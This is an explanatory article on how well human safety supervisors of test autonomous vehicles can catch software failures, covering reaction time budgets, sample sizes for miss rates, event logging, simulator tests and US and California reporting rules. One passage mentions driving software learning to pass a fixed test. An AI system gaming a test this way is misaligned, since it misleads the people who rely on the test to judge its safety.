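If the fault and the supervisor's correction each accelerate the car sideways at 2 m/s², a supervisor with 0.9 metres to spare has 0.67 seconds to react. If a separate component limited the fault to 0.5 m/s², the supervisor would have 1.7 seconds. Mole and colleagues give 1 to 2 seconds as the typical reaction time for obvious steering failures, so many supervisors could then keep the car in its lane.

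Such a limit can't apply to all steering. At 40 mph, a car limited to 0.5 m/s² couldn't follow a bend with a radius under about 640 metres. It would also be much less able to swerve around a pedestrian. The limit would have to allow for the shape of the road and for real emergencies, and the component applying it would have to keep working when the main software failed. None of the experiments described here tested such a limit.

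Lower speed helps in both examples. For example (a), with the obstacle always coming into view 54 metres ahead, the table shows how long the supervisor has to start hard braking. It also shows how many people would start too late if response times averaged 2.72 seconds (the overall average in Zhang and colleagues' data) or 1.14 seconds (the average in manufacturers' test cars). Both averages use the same log-normal spread as before.

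| Speed | Time to start braking | Too late with a 2.72 s average | Too late with a 1.14 s average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mph | 1.7 s | 77% | 14% |
| 30 mph | 3.0 s | 32% | 1% |
| 20 mph | 5.4 s | 5% | Under 0.1% |

These percentages only illustrate the effect of speed, because most of the response times behind them come from drivers who received a takeover request, and supervisors may respond more slowly to a silent failure. Still, slowing from 40 to 30 mph gives a supervisor another 1.3 seconds, more than the average response time in the manufacturers' test cars. It also makes the impact less severe if the supervisor brakes too late. A car can't always slow down this much, because driving far below the speed of surrounding traffic is also hazardous.

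### Can selection and training make supervisors reliable enough?

AVSC treats a well-selected, trained and monitored supervisor as a safeguard who can anticipate failures and control the vehicle when they happen. This view has some support, since professional test drivers respond faster on average and Waymo has a long test record.

Koopman accepts the use of trained supervisors, and in *SAE J3018 for operational safety* he urges companies to do at least what J3018 recommends, and probably more. But he objects to relying on supervisors, or blaming them, when a design defect causes something nobody could correct, such as a swerve that is over before a person can react.

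Example (b) supports Koopman's position, since it leaves less time than the fastest mean takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' data. A supervisor already holding the wheel might sometimes do better by reflex, but no company could count on that. Example (a) is more favourable to AVSC, because 1.7 seconds is enough for many trained people to brake if they recognise the failure promptly. A company therefore has to judge supervisors' reliability separately for each kind of failure.

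Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), British guidance for people who review vehicle trials, gives the example of a narrow road where a steering error might send the car into oncoming traffic before the safety driver can correct it. If fault-injection tests on a proving ground suggest this could happen, the company can't rely on the driver there. It could avoid that stretch of road, have the driver steer manually, or keep oncoming traffic away.

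A supervisor who is an adequate safeguard on a wide road could be too slow on a narrower one, where the car has less room. If the car in example (b) had 0.5 metres to spare instead of 0.9, the correction would have to take effect within half a second.

Supervisors who can't correct a fault in a proving-ground test, when they know one is coming, are unlikely to correct one they don't expect. But passing the test doesn't show that they would succeed after a month without a failure.

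A company can't train supervisors for every failure in software that is still under development, because drills only prepare them for failures that the trainers have thought of. Lowering the vehicle's speed gives supervisors more time to respond, whatever the cause of the failure. This is a good reason to limit what the vehicle can do before asking more of the supervisor.

Even a fast, correct response fails if the vehicle's controls don't work. Koopman wants the stop button and takeover functions to meet ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. Zenzic likewise tells reviewers to look for rigorous testing of any override that a safety driver depends on. If the supervisor can't intervene adequately, Zenzic expects the company to show that the software is safe without a supervisor, which would take a test programme about as large as the one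 needed before a commercial launch.

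## What data would show that supervisors are proficient?

To show that its supervisors are proficient, a company would have to record every failure that needed their intervention, including the ones they caught. It would also need enough failures to rule out an unacceptable miss rate. To be 95% confident that supervisors miss fewer than 1% of failures, for example, it would need 299 independent failures with no misses. A car that needs intervention once every 10,000 miles would take about 3 million miles to produce that many. Closed courses and simulators can produce failures much faster, but participants usually expect a test. Neither federal nor California reporting rules require a record this complete.

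### Turning the safety case into numbers

Koopman and Osyk argue that a credible safety case for road testing should support three claims: the supervisor is alert and responds in time, the supervisor manages failures adequately, and the automation fails in ways that people can effectively supervise. A company can express each claim as a share of failures. The numbers below are hypothetical.

| Claim | What to measure | Result in 200 failures |
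|---|---|---|
| People can supervise these failures | Share that leave too little time for any supervisor | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| The supervisor is alert and timely | Share of the remaining failures in which the supervisor acts too late or not at all | 6 of 190 (3.2%) |
| The supervisor manages failures adequately | Share of timely responses that don't prevent the harm | 4 of 184 (2.2%) |

These supervisors fail to prevent harm in 20 of 200 vehicle failures, so the supervisor failure probability is 10%. In 10 of those 20, nobody would have had enough time to prevent harm, as in example (b). Better supervisors wouldn't help in those cases, so the company would have to change the car or where it drives. Proving-ground tests like those in Zenzic's guidance could show which failures leave too little time.

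Koopman (2019) writes that the pattern of failures must be "appropriate" rather than low, and wants companies to revisit the safety argument as the software matures. A miss rate measured when the car failed every hour may be far too low once failures become rare enough to put the car in the "valley of degraded supervision."

Each measurement also needs a threshold. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define a safety performance indicator as a measured value with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. An average response time of 1.1 seconds becomes an indicator only if the company specifies what average would prove its claim false. The company could instead claim that supervisors act too late in fewer than 2% of failures that leave them at least 1.5 seconds to respond. If the measured share is 3%, the claim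 fails and the company has to revise its safety case. One late response may not disprove the claim, because the threshold may allow for it.

### Which failures belong in the count?

The denominator of a supervisor success rate must include every failure that needed intervention, whether or not the supervisor prevented harm. Crash reports leave out failures where the supervisor prevented a crash, and takeover logs leave out those where the supervisor never reacted.

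Some misses appear in neither the takeover record nor the collision record, such as when a car runs a red light, the supervisor doesn't react and nobody is crossing. Suppose a fleet's cars start to run a red light 100 times. Supervisors stop the car 80 times and miss 20, and two of the misses end in a collision. The two records together would show two misses in 82 failures, or 2.4%, when the true share is 20%. The company can avoid this error by defining the harm as entering the junction on red and searching its logs for every case.

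It should also decide what counts as needing intervention before it looks at how each case ended. Otherwise it could dismiss an embarrassing miss as harmless, or count a routine takeover as a save. It should count unnecessary and harmful interventions separately, for example per 1,000 miles.

### What should the company record each time?

The table shows a possible record for example (a), in which the supervisor has 1.7 seconds to start braking. Times "before impact" are the seconds left until the car would have reached the obstacle at its original speed.

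| Item | Example entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Failure onset | 4.0 s before impact, when the software dismissed a radar echo | Shows when the software went wrong |
| First visible sign | 3.0 s before impact, when the obstacle came into view | Starts the response time and the time budget |
| Gaze | On the road throughout, and on the obstacle from 2.5 s before impact | Helps separate not looking from not understanding |
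| First action | Braked 1.6 s before impact | Gives a response time of 1.4 s |
| Correctness | Correct, because the next lane was occupied | Prevents a fast but wrong action from counting as a success |
| Time budget | 1.7 s | Shows how demanding the failure was |
| Hour of shift | Third hour, 40 minutes after a break | Allows a check for fatigue |
| Experience | Seven months in the job; last real failure 19 days earlier | Allows a check for lack of practice |
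| Outcome | Stopped 6 m short | Separates saves from misses |

The company needs to record saves in as much detail as crashes to find out what distinguishes them. It also needs the total miles and hours driven to calculate how often failures occur.

Deciding when the first sign of failure became visible, and whether the supervisor responded correctly, often requires judgement. An analyst who knows that a crash followed may find the warning signs more obvious than they were at the time. Two analysts could mark each video separately, with the ending cut off, and a third could settle disagreements.

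### How many failures are enough?

If supervisors miss a share *p* of failures, their chance of catching *n* independent failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence that the true share is below *p*, this chance must be no more than 5%. The number of failures needed without a miss is therefore

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up. The last column of the table assumes one failure needing intervention every 10,000 miles.

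| To show a miss rate below | Failures needed with no misses | Failures needed with one miss | Miles needed with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 290,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 3 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 30 million |

Driving 3 million miles at an average of 30 mph would take 100,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 50 supervisors. The software would probably change many times during that driving, and each change could alter the failures that remain.

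California's minimum test mileage is much smaller. At one failure every 10,000 miles, the 50,000 miles required for light vehicles would produce five failures. Supervisors who caught all five could still be missing up to 45% of failures. The 500,000 miles required for heavy vehicles would produce 50 failures, and catching all of them would lower that limit to about 6%.

Road testing produces this evidence quickly only while the software still fails often. Templeton's figures implied that Uber's supervisors could acceptably miss about one failure in 1,500. Showing that they met this standard would take 4,493 failures without a miss. At one failure every 13 miles, Uber's cars would have had that many failures in about 58,000 miles. But the company couldn't have assumed that the same supervisors would do as well in a car that failed every 10,000 miles.

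Good supervisors can also fail a test that allows no misses. If their true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, they have a 22% chance of catching 299 failures in a row. The company should therefore set the number of failures and permitted misses in advance. If it repeats the test until its supervisors pass and reports only the last attempt, it can no longer claim 95% confidence.

The mix of failures matters too. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) criticise mileage totals partly because they don't distinguish easy miles from hard ones. A total number of failures has the same weakness, since 299 gentle drifts on an empty road wouldn't show whether supervisors can respond when the vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian. To show a 1% limit separately for five types of failure, a company would need 1,495 failures, 299 of each type.

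### Why do repeated tests on the same people count for less?

Thirty failures handled by one person give less information than 30 handled by different people, because one person's results tend to be alike. Statisticians adjust for this with the formula

equivalent independent trials = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

where *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number per person, and ρ is how closely one person's results resemble each other, from 0 to 1.

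Suppose ten supervisors each catch 30 failures. If ρ is 0.1, their 300 successes count as about 77 independent ones, enough to show a miss rate below 3.8% but not below 1%. In Mole and colleagues' simulator study, differences between people accounted for about 35% of the variation in timing. If the same figure applied to misses, the 300 successes would count as only 27, too few to show a miss rate below 10%. Timing may not be a good guide to misses, but a company whose supervisors never miss can't estimate ρ from its own results, so it has to assume a cautious value.

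Because of the first-failure effect, the company should also report each person's first failure separately.

Testing many people only a few times can fail to identify weak supervisors. Suppose one supervisor in ten misses 20% of failures and the others miss none, so the group average is 2%. If each supervisor takes three tests, a weak one has a 51% chance of passing them all. A company therefore needs to test many people to judge the group, and to test each person many times to find those who need help.

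### Where can the failures come from?

| Source | Main advantage | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced faults on a closed course | A real car, with a known failure onset | Supervisors may expect a fault, or know that the obstacle is soft |
| Simulator | Dangerous failures that researchers can repeat exactly | Participants expect a test and face no physical danger |
| Replay after a takeover | An estimate of what the software would have done | The result depends on how the simulated road users behave |
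| Fleet logs | Real shifts, traffic and attention | Failures that nobody noticed are easily lost |

On a closed course, the company could hide faults among ordinary sessions. If 50 supervisors each drove there for an hour a month and one session in five contained a fault, they would face 120 faults a year, or 300 (six each) in two and a half years. If ρ were 0.1 and nobody missed any of the 300, the result would show a miss rate below about 1.5%. But supervisors would meet a fault every five hours of track driving on average, far more often than in a mature car on the road, so the measured miss rate would probably be too low.

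Comparing these results with those from announced faults would show how much expecting a fault shortens response times. If supervisors brake after 0.8 seconds when they expect a fault and 1.5 seconds when they don't, surprise adds 0.7 seconds. The company could then check whether response times to similar failures in its fleet logs are even longer.

Simulators can include a child stepping into the road or an oncoming lorry, which a closed course can only imitate with dummies. It isn't always clear which way simulator results are biased, because expecting a test makes people more alert, but knowing that nobody can get hurt may make them less careful.

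Engineers can replay a real takeover, as Waymo does in simulation, by removing the supervisor's action from the recording and letting the software continue. They have to assume how other road users would have reacted, so they should run many versions with different assumptions and report how many end badly.

Mistakes in replay can make supervisors look better than they are. Suppose supervisors take over 1,000 times, of which 100 were necessary, and miss another 10 failures. The true miss rate is 10 in 110, or 9%. If the replay wrongly counts 5% of the 900 unnecessary takeovers as necessary, that adds 45 false successes, and the miss rate appears to be 10 in 155, or 6%. Replaying takeovers also can't reveal failures in which nobody took over. To find those, the company has to replay ordinary driving, or search it for moments when the car ran a red light, left its lane or another driver braked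 hard.

Fleet logs are the only source that records how supervisors behave at the end of a real shift. They are weakest for identifying failures, because software that failed to detect a pedestrian may leave no record that a pedestrian was there. A random sample of video, reviewed by people who don't know whether the supervisor took over, would help estimate how many failures are missing from the logs.

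### PADA-AD, an example of a standard test

Researchers usually design their own takeover experiments, which makes the results hard to compare. In *PADA-AD Test*, Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues (2022) propose a standard method for driving simulators. The name refers to perception, awareness, decision and action in automated driving. They developed the method for a research association of German carmakers and suppliers, mainly to compare warnings and displays in Level 3 cars. The participants were volunteers, not safety supervisors.

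The simulated car drives itself at 100 km/h on a three-lane motorway while the driver does a visual search task on a low screen. After about 45 seconds, the car issues a takeover request. In most scenarios, a row of beacons appears in its lane at the same moment, 221 metres (8 seconds) ahead. The test has 12 scenarios and takes about 15 minutes.

Eight of the twelve scenarios require the driver to change lanes. In four of those eight, a faster vehicle is also coming up behind, so the driver must brake and let it pass first. In the four scenarios that don't require a lane change, the driver still receives a request, so drivers can't learn to swerve every time. A test for supervisors could likewise include moments when the car looks as if it might fail but doesn't, and count unnecessary interventions.

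The method collects much of the data that an event record needs. It records when drivers first look at the road, look in a mirror, steer, and brake. It also counts collisions and near-collisions, which Schömig and colleagues define as coming within 1 second of a collision. Drivers rate how critical each situation felt.

Early trials showed how easily drivers can anticipate what a test will require. Drivers in the first trial, all employees of the research institute, learned what to expect and could tell from the sudden sound of surrounding traffic that they would have to brake. Schömig and colleagues removed the sound, cut the number of scenarios from 15 to 12 and added more variety to those that needed no lane change. They also found that drivers often braked unnecessarily, probably because this was the easiest way to switch the automation off. Braking quickly therefore doesn't prove that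 a driver understood the situation.

Schömig and colleagues also tried a time budget of 5.5 seconds. Drivers reacted faster and more strongly, but they had more critical situations, especially collisions with the obstacle. Drivers often responded before they could have fully assessed the traffic, so the researchers kept 8 seconds for the final version. That budget suits a test of informed decisions at Level 3. A supervisor may have less than 2 seconds, so a good result at 8 seconds wouldn't show that they could cope with a silent failure.

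A version without takeover requests comes closer to supervision. The researchers asked thirty drivers to watch a video while using a Level 2 system, even though drivers of such systems must watch the road. The hazard appeared 10 seconds ahead. One group of ten received a reminder after looking away for more than 4 seconds, another received a message when the hazard appeared telling them to watch the traffic, and the third received no help.

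Critical situations with the obstacle were more common in the group without help. Drivers in the other groups also tended to look up and intervene sooner, but people varied so much in how often they checked the road that none of these differences was statistically significant. Groups of ten can reveal large differences between displays but are far too small to establish a low miss rate. If ten people each met eight obstacles and avoided them all, that would at best show a miss rate below 3.7%, and the limit would be higher after allowing for repeated tests of the same people.

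Schömig and colleagues intend PADA-AD for use during development, not for final approval. They also found that moving it to a test track would take much effort for limited benefit. To adapt the method for supervisors, researchers would have to remove the search task and the takeover request, shorten the time budgets, and leave long, irregular gaps between failures. They would also have to report every miss, since PADA-AD mostly compares averages.

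A fixed sequence would also let supervisors memorise the test if they took it every year. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn that automated driving software can similarly learn to pass a fixed test, and describe randomly varying the test cases as a remedy. A standard for supervisors should therefore fix the difficulty and the scoring but vary the scenes and their timing.

### What do companies have to report?

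The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires crash reports from the manufacturers and operators it names. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers crashes in which the automation was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, including crashes of prototypes with a safety driver aboard. The 30-second window also brings in many crashes just after a supervisor takes over, including those the takeover may have caused.

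Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For vehicles with Level 3 to 5 systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious crashes of these vehicles monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something.

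In each case, a report requires a collision. NHTSA rejected proposals to add near misses and fleet mileage (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026). It said that near misses would increase the reporting burden, and that the order is meant to give early warning of possible defects, not to compare companies. It can still request mileage during an investigation. This approach is reasonable for finding defective cars, but not for measuring how well people supervise them.

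California used to collect data on more takeovers than it does now. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, required companies to keep data on disengagements caused by a detected failure or by a need for safe operation. In April 2026, the California DMV announced new rules that replaced disengagement reports with reports of system failures. According to the DMV, companies now report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the automated system from driving reliably.

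California's DMV argues that the old reports included many routine and precautionary takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* presents the change, which companies had requested, as a way to focus on safety-critical events. The new reports focus more on the failures that matter for supervision, but they still omit several groups of events.

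| Rule | What triggers a report | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Federal order | A crash during automated driving or within 30 seconds afterwards | Saves, near misses and fleet mileage |
| California's former rule | A disengagement because of a failure or for safety | Failures that the driver missed |
| California's 2026 rule | A test driver's takeover in response to a system failure | Missed failures, precautionary takeovers and takeovers from software that was working properly |

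California's new rule also leaves room for interpretation. A company might not regard it as a malfunction if software fails to recognise an unusual obstacle that it was never designed to detect, even though the supervisor would have to intervene. Reporting duties vary with the type of permit and whether the vehicle needs a driver, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech.

California also requires companies to describe their safety case, including how their evidence supports it, but they don't have to submit all the evidence. The department could therefore read an argument that supervisors are proficient without seeing the events behind it, though it can ask for more information about particular incidents.

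### Can companies keep the record confidential?

Companies may object to publishing their supervisors' saves for the same commercial reason that Tesla gave for withholding its crash data. NHTSA responds that police reports and public databases already contain most of the crash information. Companies can request confidentiality for only three items: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written narrative. The narrative is an obvious place to describe what the supervisor did, so removing parts of it could hide the most useful details.

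NHTSA's answer doesn't work for saves, because police don't file reports on crashes that were avoided. But the public could still judge the supervisors if a company published the number of failures, misses and supervisors, grouped by type of failure and time budget. The company wouldn't have to reveal locations or how its software works.

Outsiders would still need a way to check these totals. In a presentation to San Francisco's transportation authority, Koopman (2023) recommended that cities require data on injuries, crashes, traffic violations and disruption to emergency services, and that someone be able to audit what companies report. He argues that the technology won't succeed without public trust, which depends on transparency. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* also supports mandatory federal reporting.

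NHTSA declined to add independent verification to its crash reports because it would delay them and add to the burden of reporting. It looks for unreported crashes in police reports, news stories and complaints. An audit of supervisors could take longer because it isn't meant to give early warning. An auditor bound by confidentiality could fully check a random sample of 29 recorded events. If the company had mislabelled 10% of all its recorded events, the auditor would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The auditor would also need to sample driving in which the company had recorded no failure, to look for events missing from the record.

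### Is it fair to test supervisors without warning?

A surprise test can frighten or injure the supervisor, and on a public road it could endanger people who never agreed to take part, so the industry's guidance against injecting faults there is sound. On a closed course, the company can use soft obstacles, limit the speed and have an independent system ready to stop the car.

Deception is harder to avoid. Announcing each fault would measure prepared responses, but supervisors can't consent to tests the company never mentions. In a Level 2 study, Schömig and colleagues asked drivers to watch a video instead of the road. They raise the related concern that researchers need to discuss whether to induce distraction that conflicts with the law and with drivers' natural behaviour.

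A company could ask for consent when it hires supervisors, telling them that some closed-course sessions will contain faults without saying which ones. This makes the tests somewhat less surprising, which the company should acknowledge when it reports the results, but it lets supervisors know what they have agreed to and withdraw if they wish. The company should also explain each test afterwards and offer a break before the supervisor returns to the road.

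Supervisors also need to know how the company will use the results. If they could lose their jobs over one missed fault, they have a reason to warn each other about the tests, which would make the results less reliable. Retraining after a first miss gives them less reason to do so. Someone who keeps missing faults after retraining shouldn't supervise on public roads, and the company should tell supervisors this before asking for their consent.
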